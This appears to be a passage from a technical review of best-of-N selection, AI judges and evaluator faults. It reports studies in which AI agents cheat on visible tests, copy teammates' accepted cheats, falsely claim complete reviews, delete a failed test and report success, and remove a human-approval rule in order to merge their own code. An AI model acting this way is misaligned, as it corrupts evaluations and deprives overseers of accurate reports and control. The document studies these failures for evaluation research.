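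Whether an agent cheats also depends on its instructions and on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% cheated. Both formulas above assume that candidates are independent. If the agents in a pool can read one another's work, a single cheat could lead most of them to cheat, and drawing more candidates would then mainly add copies of it.

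### Tests written by models

A system that selects by testing often has to write its own tests, as CodeMonkeys did. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by models. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on that question.

Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks, drawn from existing agent benchmarks, and asked them to write a checking program rather than solve the task. The program had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models had never seen. The invalid ones included 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in the checks, fake signs of success or interfere with the checking.

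Depending on the model, the checking programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions, averaged over tasks, which puts f between about 4% and 21%. They accepted between 1% and 14% of the attacks. Their handling of valid solutions was much worse, since they accepted only 21% to 70% of them. So the assumption that correct programs always pass does not hold for tests of this kind. If t is the chance that a correct program passes, the ceiling becomes

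correct share of passing candidates = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The checks by GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main comparison, passed correct candidates at a rate t of 0.67 and incorrect ones at a rate f of 0.054. If half the candidates are correct, about 93% of those that pass are correct. If one in a hundred is correct, that share falls to 11%. These percentages are rough because t and f are averages over very different tasks.

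Stroebl and colleagues had considered wrongly rejected programs the smaller problem, because a system can keep sampling until a correct one passes. They noted that a test might reject every correct solution but did not know whether this happened in practice. It happened often in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, which cover nine of the models. Checking programs that rejected every solution, good or bad, produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections. In a customer-service task at a bank, for example, GPT-6 Astra drew up a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless lookup, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. Sampling more candidates helps in such a case only if one happens to avoid the lookup. Programs that reject everything also make f look low, since they never pass a wrong solution.

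People also make mistakes when writing checks. Before the experiment, Yin and colleagues audited the benchmarks' own checking programs and dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of those because the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

Models could test their checks before submitting them, but this often failed to reveal the errors because the solutions they used rested on the same mistaken assumptions. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests. A model that omits the century rule from a date parser is unlikely to test 29/02/1900, so a program with that mistake would pass almost every time, even if f is low on average. VerifierBench does not capture this effect because its invalid solutions did not come from the model that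 wrote the checks.

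## What goes wrong when the evaluator is an AI judge

An AI judge can compare a program with the whole request, so it might notice a mistake that no test covers, such as the date parser's missing century rule. But it usually has only a record of the program or of the agent's work, and must infer from that whether the program works. A program that merely looks right can therefore score as well as one that works.

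### What an AI judge sees

When a judge reads code, it has to work out what the code would do. Suppose the date parser calculates leap years incorrectly in a function called `is_leap_year`, under a comment that reads "handles leap years". The name and the comment make the code look complete, and the judge finds the error only if it checks the arithmetic.

A transcript holds more evidence, because it includes the commands an agent ran and their output. But it also includes the agent's explanations and the results of tests the agent wrote, and the line "all tests passed" looks the same whether those tests were hard or trivial.

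A final report is the agent's own summary of its work. It is quick to read, but a judge that reads nothing else can't tell a true account from an equally plausible false one.

A screenshot shows what a user would see at one moment. It leaves out saved files, settings and anything that has scrolled off the screen.

Some judges can also open files and run commands, which gives them evidence that the agent didn't select.

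### Screenshots compared with the state of the application

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge misses when it relies on screenshots. They built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and development tools. Each task has a checking program that reads the application's actual state after the agent finishes, for example by opening the saved spreadsheet or the browser's settings database.

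For 120 of the tasks, human annotators, the checking programs and an AI judge all graded the same completed runs. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered, then used screenshots of those steps to mark each item on a checklist. It could request more screenshots if needed. The humans agreed with the checking programs on 113 tasks and with the judge on 95.

The difference was smaller for individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time and the judge did 92.2% of the time. A task counts as done only if every item passes, and tasks average about seven items, so a modest error rate per item becomes a large one per task.

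Wei and colleagues attribute the judge's errors to serious mistakes that look small on a crowded screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The screenshot looks nearly right, but a program that reads the cells detects the mistake. The judge did even worse on tasks that relied heavily on a terminal, because it had only the lines visible on the screen. Selection makes these near misses more important, because the judge can pass over runs with obvious errors and choose one whose error doesn't show.

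Two features of the comparison favour the checking programs. First, the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that had at least one requirement a program couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. Second, the programs had already been repaired. Before the repairs, their verdicts matched the humans' 85.2% of the time, not far above the judge's 79%. To find the faults, the team ran 450 easy tasks and had an AI evaluator judge each one. The evaluator and the checking program disagreed on 159 tasks. The program was faulty in 76 of these, and the team's automatic procedure repaired 68 of them. So an AI evaluator can help find faulty checking programs, even where it would be a poor replacement for working ones.

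### Confident reports and long transcripts

When an agent fails, falsely claiming success is worse for the user than admitting failure, but an AI judge may well score it higher. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the two kinds of failed run on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. All three rated the runs that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than the runs that falsely claimed success. After Advani removed explicit admissions of failure from the comparison, the judges still rated the false success as the better run in roughly 68% to 86% of pairs.

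Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and write no closing message. The judges treated a longer and more complicated series of actions as a sign of success, even if none of the actions changed anything. Reward models seem to have a similar weakness with code. In a test by Gui and colleagues, the incorrect programs that the models ranked near the top were longer than other incorrect programs.

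Missing information doesn't explain these errors. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification changed its accuracy from 0.640 to 0.632, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these judges are a year or more behind the strongest current models, which may be harder to mislead.

Confident wording alone doesn't necessarily persuade an AI judge. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which a fixed, persuasive reply with nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons before an older GPT-4 judge. An agent's misleading report is harder to dismiss because it usually describes some real work along with the false claim.

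### How often agents' reports are wrong

A preference for confident reports would do little harm if the reports were nearly always true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' reports are true with OverclaimBench, a benchmark that asks agents to review collections of files and report how they did so. The five scenarios were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's coming weeks of work. All the files fitted into each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

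The researchers hid one to four defects in each collection and recorded which files the agents opened. They counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's commands included at least one line found only in that file. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, completed 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
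| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in four out of five of those runs they hid the gap in their reports. At most 366 agents could truthfully claim a complete review, while 409 falsely claimed one. A judge that read only the reports and believed these claims would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

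The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, so a judge would sometimes be right to mark them down. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were especially hard to find. These agents also warn the user that the review is unfinished, and a system that selects the most complete-sounding report discards that warning.

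These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, since simpler collections didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed set of rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every finding Opus classed as severe.

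Severe overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound better or more thoroughly checked than it is, occurred in 1.8% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported "Integration Tests Converted". Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, occurred in 1.9% of sessions. One agent removed the rule that a person must approve changes to a project's main code, merged its own changes and then restored the rule. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, so that rate may not apply to other users.

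Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat but got a much larger figure. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The two results are compatible because *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a case as severe only if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work. The larger figure is more relevant to selection, because a minor false claim may be enough to change the order of two almost equal candidates.

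A judge can do better if it checks the report against the transcript. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, and 93 when they also gave it guidance on the usual kinds of false claim.

### Choosing every action instead of the finished program

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge while the agent is still working, rather than on finished work as in the earlier examples. At each turn, a generator proposes N actions, each usually one or more terminal commands. A second model, the selector, reads the task, the record of earlier turns and the N proposals, then picks one, giving a short reason. The system runs only that action, adds the output to the record and repeats the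 process. The selector doesn't see the generator's private reasoning, and it chooses before any of the proposed actions has been run.

In this arrangement, the selector compares single actions instead of finished programs. This suits agents that work on a user's own machine, where it is hard to run eight complete attempts side by side.

The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B, which solve about 47% and 73% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 on their own. The selectors were stronger. Kimi-K3 solves about 88% on its own, and estimates for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash range from 82% to 90%. Each combination made 356 attempts, four at each of the 89 tasks. An attempt counted as a pass if it passed the benchmark's final tests, which are not used in the selection.

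| Selector | N | Passes, Qwen3.6 | Passes, K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 169 | 261 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 189 | 278 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 187 | 277 |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 | 207 | 275 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 186 | 271 |

Every selector improved on the generator alone. The largest gain came from Kimi-K3 with eight proposals, which raised Qwen3.6's passes from 169 to 207. In the other three pairings, eight proposals gave slightly fewer passes than four. This is weak evidence of overoptimisation, because the differences are small enough to be chance and more attempts reached the eight-hour time limit with eight proposals. The generator and selector together produced between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text as the generator alone.

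Compared with a random pick from the same proposals, the selectors more often chose to edit a file or run a test and less often chose only to read something. They also chose longer commands. These often combined several useful steps, and attempts took 40% to 50% fewer turns, though a preference for length might be a fault in a judge of finished work. The selector's instructions also encouraged these choices by calling for genuine progress and concrete actions whose results the agent could check.

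Selection sometimes corrected the generator's mistakes. In one task, Qwen3.6 had to repair a software package, and one of the package's tests was still failing. Qwen3.6 dismissed the failure as unrelated in all eight proposals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picked one that still included reading the failing code, and the agent then fixed it. Without selection, Qwen3.6 submitted work that failed the package's tests in three of four attempts.

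### A script that ran and an answer that was already published

In another task, Qwen3.6 passed all four times without a selector and failed with Kimi-K3 as the selector. The task was to merge user records from three sources and report conflicting values under the labels `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. At the fourth turn, six of the eight proposals used these labels, but five of the six wrote a script without running it. Kimi-K3 chose a proposal that wrote and ran a script but labelled the values `a`, `b` and `c`. Its stated reason was that running the script allowed immediate verification. It rejected the one proposal that ran a script with the right labels because it predicted that the script would crash.

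The chosen script crashed as well. The agent fixed the crash and ran a check that compared the report with the agent's own labels and printed "ALL CHECKS PASSED!" Kimi-K3 then picked the only proposal that submitted the work, calling the task "fully complete and verified". The benchmark's tests checked for `source_a` and failed. Kimi-K3 could see the required labels throughout, but it gave more weight to a script that ran and later to a check that couldn't detect the error.

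The second case, a task called mteb-retrieve, ended in a pass. The selector chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, on the grounds that the expected answer was probably defined there. Over the following turns it kept choosing commands that downloaded this code and read the reference solution. A single attempt might have found this shortcut without a selector, but here the selector repeatedly chose it over the alternatives. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that when a task is ambiguous, a selector that looks only for progress may favour such shortcuts.

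### The audit of passing attempts

To find out how often this happened, Bhandari and colleagues audited all 2,300 passing attempts. They used another AI judge, a later version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could run commands and search the complete record, the tests and the reference solution. It classed 17 as reward hacking, for example because the agent had copied a published answer or made a program exit early to avoid a crash that the tests would have detected.

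The higher pass rates with selection came almost entirely from legitimate solutions. Reward hacking accounted for 4 of the 430 passes without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with it (0.7%). Of those 13, nine occurred with four proposals per turn and four with eight. None of the 207 passes by Qwen3.6 with Kimi-K3 and eight proposals involved reward hacking.

No pairing of generator and selector had more than three cases, which is too few to show whether any pairing changed the rate. The auditing model is also from the same family as one of the selectors, so it might overlook the same shortcuts.

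A bigger limitation is that the audit covers only attempts that passed. It leaves out the merged user records, where the agent's own check misled the selector but the result failed the benchmark's tests. Such errors appear as wrong submissions, in which the agent declares the task finished but fails the final tests. For Qwen3.6, wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of attempts without selection to 34.6% with eight proposals. For K2-Horizon, they stayed at about 20%, and its gains came mostly from fewer attempts running out of context or ending in an error. Selection therefore didn't increase wrong submissions overall, which is better evidence than the audit that the selectors mostly chose well.

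Selection made Qwen3.6's claims more honest but made no real difference to K2-Horizon's. On 36 hard tasks, the researchers' AI judge found that Qwen3.6 made claims that its checks didn't support in 69% of attempts without selection and 50% with selection from eight proposals. For K2-Horizon, the figures were 28% and 30%.

### How far the result extends

Bhandari and colleagues' study shows that a judge can improve an agent when the judge is much more capable than the generator and chooses among a few proposals. A developer who already uses the strongest available model as the generator has no stronger model to use as the selector. The researchers didn't test a weaker selector, or one that judged its own model's proposals. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 gained almost nothing from choosing among its own finished attempts.

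Eight proposals is a small number for one choice, but the selector makes about 34 choices in an attempt. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is a harmful shortcut that the selector always prefers, and that the proposals are independent. These are the chances that the agent takes the shortcut at least once:

| Method | Turns | Proposals per turn | Chance of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
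| No selection | 65 | 1 | 6% |
| Selection | 34 | 8 | 24% |
| Selection | 34 | 64 | 89% |

The first two rows use Qwen3.6's average number of turns, and the third assumes that this number wouldn't fall further. An agent can sometimes undo a bad action later, which would reduce the harm. The study didn't go beyond eight proposals, so it couldn't have detected such a rise.

It also doesn't show how often the generator and selector overlook the same requirement. The final tests count such an attempt as a wrong submission, but the published totals don't separate these attempts from those in which the selector rejected a better option.

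## Whether the evaluator is what the system really optimises

People sometimes say that a system that selects by an internal score "really" optimises that score, whatever the user asked for. This can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three meanings of "target"

The selection target is the quantity that the selection rule maximises. In best-of-N this is the proxy score, which anyone can confirm by reading the rule.

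A generator's aim is what it is disposed to bring about. The term describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply wishes or feelings. A generator aims at the score if it tends to write the high-scoring program when a high score and the user's request call for different programs. A single program that games a test doesn't establish this, because a generator with varied output will sometimes write one by accident.

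The development target is the measure a team uses to choose which prompts, models and settings to keep. It may be the internal score, but it may also be a held-out test result or the number of customer complaints.

In the date parser example, the selection rule favoured C because leaving out the century rule made the code easier to read. Nothing suggests that the generator left it out for that reason. In this case, the score was the target of selection but not the generator's aim.

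### The argument that the score is the target

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Given the candidates, the served output depends only on their scores.
2. Where the score and the user's aim favour different candidates, the rule serves the one with the higher score.
3. More candidates make such cases likelier.
4. So the system optimises the score.

Premise 1 is true by construction, apart from ties. The user's needs affect which candidate the system serves only if they affect the scores. If D had scored 9.8 instead of 9.4, the system would have served D. If the user had been cleaning up a register of births instead of booking dental appointments, D would have been a much better choice, but the system would still have served C.

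The best objection is that the words "given the candidates" leave out most of the optimisation. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, measured optimisation by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. By that measure, the generator does nearly all the optimisation. If every string of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 200 × log(100,000), or about 2,300 nats. If the generator leaves half a nat of uncertainty per token, or 100 nats in total, it has narrowed the possibilities by about 2,200 nats, and best-of-64 adds at most 3.17 nats.

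So if a system usually serves useful programs, that is mostly because of the generator. But those last three nats can determine whether the user gets C or D, and only the score affects which one is selected. The objection limits how much the selection target matters, but it doesn't show that the target is anything other than the score.

Premise 2 is also true by construction, though it covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because mistakes lower in the ranking don't affect the user. One could also object that when the score and the aim agree, the rule follows the aim as closely as it follows the score. If they agree on 99 requests in 100, someone who believes the system optimises correctness will predict 99 outputs correctly. That belief is a good approximation, but it doesn't help them anticipate the exception.

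Premise 3 is the weakest. Selection pressure grows slowly with N, so a larger pool may still contain no program that exploits a rare fault in the evaluator. If one program in a million does, a system must generate about 690,000 candidates for an even chance of getting one.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous, which becomes clear when true quality rises all the way up the ranking. Take the earlier model in which a score is true quality plus an equally variable, normally distributed error:

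| N | Best true quality in the pool | True quality of the served program | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

As the pool grows, the served program falls further short of the best one available, and in that sense the gap between score and aim widens. But the served program also gets better, so the user has no reason to want a smaller pool except to save compute. Larger pools do harm only if quality falls near the top of the ranking, which depends on how the evaluator's largest errors are distributed.

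The conclusion therefore holds for the selection target, but it doesn't imply that more selection makes the served programs worse. The argument also doesn't cover the generator's aim or the development target.

### Four test cases

Suppose half of a generator's programs are correct, and compare a single attempt with best-of-64 under different evaluators:

| Evaluator | Correct, N = 1 | Correct, N = 64 |
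|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Rewards a comment claiming success | 50% | 21% |
| The same, once every program has the comment | 50% | 50% |

With a perfect evaluator, the rule would still maximise the score, but no output could show whether the system optimises the score or correctness. To be perfect, however, an evaluator must correctly score every program that the generator might write. Adding a test for 29/02/1900 would make the evaluator rank D first among the four date parsers, but it would still give full marks for correctness to a fifth program that only stored the answers to all nine tests.

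A random evaluator gives each candidate a fresh random number between 0 and 1. At N = 64 the winning score averages 0.98, but every candidate is equally likely to win. Users therefore get the same distribution of programs as they would from single attempts, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. The system maximises its score without optimising anything about its programs.

The result changes if the evaluator computes an arbitrary number from the program's text, so that the same program always gets the same score. Average quality stays the same, but the system now consistently favours certain programs on arbitrary grounds, and the divergence returns to about 3.17 nats. Selection changes what users get only if the score depends at least partly on the program.

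Suppose the evaluator that rewards a comment claiming success ignores everything else, 5% of programs contain such a comment, and only a fifth of those programs are correct. A pool of 64 programs then has a 96% chance of containing at least one with the comment. The user therefore nearly always gets a program with the comment, even though the generator has no special tendency to write it.

Suppose the developers notice that commented programs score well and add a line to the prompt asking for the comment. If the code doesn't change, internal scores rise and every program ties. The system then picks at random, and half the served programs are correct again. In this unusual case, gaming the evaluator through the prompt undoes the damage from selection.

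In the remaining case, the generator's prompt describes how its programs will be judged, which can change what it writes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as an evaluator, if the helper supplies the training signal or if the main system has situational awareness, meaning knowledge of the circumstances it operates in. Best-of-N involves no training, but a prompt that describes the evaluator provides some of that awareness.

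Such information can have a large effect in either direction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. The overall drop doesn't show what the models were optimising for, because a model that follows instructions and one that optimises only for passing could both cheat less under that threat.

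### Turner on reward and graders

The best-known argument against equating a system's score with its aim is about reinforcement learning, and comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather have the reward than the pizza.

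Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose goal is reward. On this view, reward is the signal that a training algorithm uses to change a network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and these may have been about something else, such as pizza. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write careful programs or to look for the test file, depending on what earned the reward, and it could learn either habit without having reward as a goal.

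A note added in September 2023 limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded outputs more probable and don't plan ahead with a model of the world. The limit matters because gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, as the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts. Other critics pointed to agents that plan by searching for high reward, where calling reward the target seems natural. One reader suggested separating the training algorithm's target from the trained model's. This would settle a good part of the dispute, since Turner's main claim is about the trained model.

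Turner has since distinguished reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn reward, such as storing the answers to unit tests. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to edit its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

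In November 2022 Turner published two further essays, the first with Garrett Baker, about systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he discovers plans that his mother overrates, and he has every reason to choose them. An actor that wants high ratings would likewise search for the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

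Some readers thought that the grader could reliably catch bad plans because judging a plan is easier than devising one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. Others replied that giving an agent the right values directly has a similar problem, since the people who instil those values also make mistakes. Another objection was that the error a grader adds may be tolerable if its ratings differ only slightly from what people want. Turner's answer depends on the search being strong enough to find the plans where the difference is large.

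#### Does best-of-N optimise a grader?

Turner later clarified that by "optimising a grader" he meant that the grader's output is the main or only quantity the actor optimises. Someone who thinks of five plans for the day and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't doing this, because they want to have fun and use the rating as a guide. They could reconsider a plan that sounded suspiciously good.

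A rule that takes the maximum score can't reject a program because its score is suspiciously high, since the score is all it uses. The rule therefore fits Turner's description even if the generator doesn't. A generator trained on the same score may have learned to write working programs. In that case it would keep writing them if the score were removed, but the rule would have no basis for choosing among them.

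Turner's actor is only a partial match for ordinary best-of-N, because it searches for plans that fool the grader. Ordinary best-of-N doesn't search for such plans, so misleading programs appear in the pool only as often as the generator happens to write them. A small pool can therefore be fairly safe even with a flawed evaluator. Turner accepts something similar about everyday decisions, writing that a choice among three research directions may occasionally lead to a serious mistake, but that he doesn't expect it to be fatal.

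### Selection and control

Demski draws a related distinction between two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. A selection process can construct any of its options, get feedback on each and keep one, so only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one path. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make next.

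Best-of-N over finished programs is selection, while an agent's repair of a live database is control, because deleting a table changes what every later command can do. Many systems combine the two. A chess program can't take back a move, so playing the game is control, but it selects each move by searching through many possibilities.

The distinction between selection and control helps explain why a selection target is easier to identify than a generator's aim. In selection, the options and their scores are explicit, and one can compare the winner with a randomly chosen option. A controller takes only one path, so a claim about its aim depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, and testing that claim requires experiments that vary the circumstances.

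Demski regards a filter as the most basic form of selection, and a weak one because it runs only once. Repetition makes selection much stronger, as in evolution. The turn-level method that Bhandari and colleagues tested repeats selection inside a control process, choosing one of eight proposed actions about 34 times per attempt. If the proposals are independent, each choice adds at most 1.20 nats, so a whole attempt could accumulate up to 41, compared with at most 1.20 for choosing once among eight finished programs. The actual total was probably well below 41, because the proposals at a given turn often resembled one another. Even so, the limit is far higher than a pool of whole programs of any practical size could reach.

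Another weakness of search inside a controller, according to Demski, is that it can do only as well as its model of the environment, while the agent's success depends on what actually happens. Bhandari and colleagues' selector, for example, didn't predict that the script it chose for the user records would crash.

### What agents learn from accepted work

A generator can shift towards what an evaluator scores highly without any change to its weights. Vaid's 17 experiments kept the models fixed and varied what the agents could read. Every problem had one visible test with a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs and told agents that couldn't complete the task as specified to write ABORT and explain why. An agent therefore couldn't get a perfect test score without breaking the rules, which makes this a fairly direct test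 of whether a generator pursues the score or follows its instructions.

Agents working alone broke the rules 7% of the time. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled each one "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Agents that saw an accepted cheat there cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for those that saw only honest work.

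Much of the initial cheating came from one sentence telling agents that a submission was accepted when it passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, although they had seen no one else's work. Team agents with an empty record and without this sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Selection would magnify this difference. On these problems, only programs that cheat pass every test, so best-of-N with the visible tests as evaluator returns a cheating program whenever any of the N attempts cheats. If attempts are independent, best-of-4 would return a cheating program in 22% of cases without the sentence and 90% with it.

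The effect of seeing cheats varied by model:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

#### Permission or method

An accepted cheat may signal to an agent that cheating is allowed, or it may only show the agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which applies a theory of delinquency to AI agents, notes that a single message from a peer can have both effects.

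Vaid's results support both explanations. When the record included labels and the acceptance sentence, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. When only the labels were removed, 74 of 84 still copied it, so most agents didn't need that sign of approval. But changing the label did reduce copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had overturned the decision and the cheater had been penalised.

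Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. The note didn't change which programs would pass, so an agent that aimed only at passing would have ignored it. At least some of the agents that cheated, especially those using gpt-4.1, seem to have acted on what they thought was acceptable. Their behaviour is therefore less alarming as a sign of their goals, but a user whose system serves the resulting program is no better off.

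Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on new problems mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 16,129 of the 20,111 agents were gpt-5.6-luna. Cheating also began without a planted example at Google DeepMind, which gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing results, boycotting the work or filing complaints.

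#### A test in a repository

Candidates in strict best-of-N can't read one another's work, but a coding agent can read a repository that contains previously selected programs. If someone merged a program that gamed its evaluation, it could influence every candidate for later requests.

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) tested this with 200 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The repository was a small checkout library with a function that adds sales tax. Two tests implied a rate of 15%, while a third required a price of 100 to become 116. An agent could pass all three only by special-casing that input or changing the tests. In some versions, the code already contained a special case for another input, marked as approved in a comment.

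No agent hardcoded the answer. The old special case was present in the code in 80 of the runs, and zero copies in 80 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, far below 94%. But none of those 80 agents removed the special case either, so a gamed program may stay in a project even if nobody copies it.

Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's result to what each system accepts, and the acceptance sentence certainly had a large effect. But the choice of model could explain the difference just as well. Mawer tested only Claude models, and the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments never cheated. Claude models aren't generally immune, though, as Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. Running Mawer's repository test with gpt-5.6-luna would help separate the two explanations.

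### When developers raise the score

Developers can optimise an internal score even if the generator doesn't tend to pursue it. Suppose a team tries 40 prompts, each on 100 tasks, and the true success rate is 50% for every prompt. By chance alone, the best prompt will appear to solve about 61% of the tasks. If the team keeps that prompt, it has applied best-of-40 to prompts, and the entire apparent improvement comes from the winner's curse. Repeating this over many rounds strengthens the selection, which can favour prompts that benefit from systematic faults in the evaluator as well as those that score well by luck.

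Asking an agent for a better score can have a similar effect. *Chasing the Public Score* examined machine-learning projects in which a user repeatedly pressed a coding agent to improve its result on a public evaluation file whose answers were in the agent's workspace. In 403 of the 1,326 runs, which covered 13 agents, the agent used shortcuts that raised the public score without improving performance on a hidden evaluation. Stronger models did this more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between capability and exploitation. The user's requests made the public score the target, and the agents raised it in ways the user presumably didn't want.

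Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* describes an even larger gap between development scores and performance. Systems that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, and 20 of 50 attempts to create an agent scored zero. Solutions fitted to the examples explain only part of these low scores, since some of the programs failed to run.

A team can judge its system's progress by a different measure from the one the system uses to select outputs. CodeMonkeys selected outputs using tests that the model had written, but its developers measured the result with the benchmark's hidden tests, so a rise in internal scores alone would not have counted as progress. This protection weakens if a team repeatedly changes its system in response to the same hidden tests, because each change it keeps builds some information about those tests into the design.

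## How selection relates to reinforcement learning

Although best-of-N doesn't change the generator as reinforcement learning does, for every N there is a reinforcement learning problem whose solution is the best-of-N distribution. Writing out that problem shows the reward that best-of-N implicitly optimizes and where ordinary training on the same score would behave differently.

### Best-of-N as the solution to a training problem

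Developers who train a language model on a score usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, the model tends to lose other skills and to find the evaluator's faults. Training then looks for the distribution P that maximises

average reward under P − β × KL(P‖Q)

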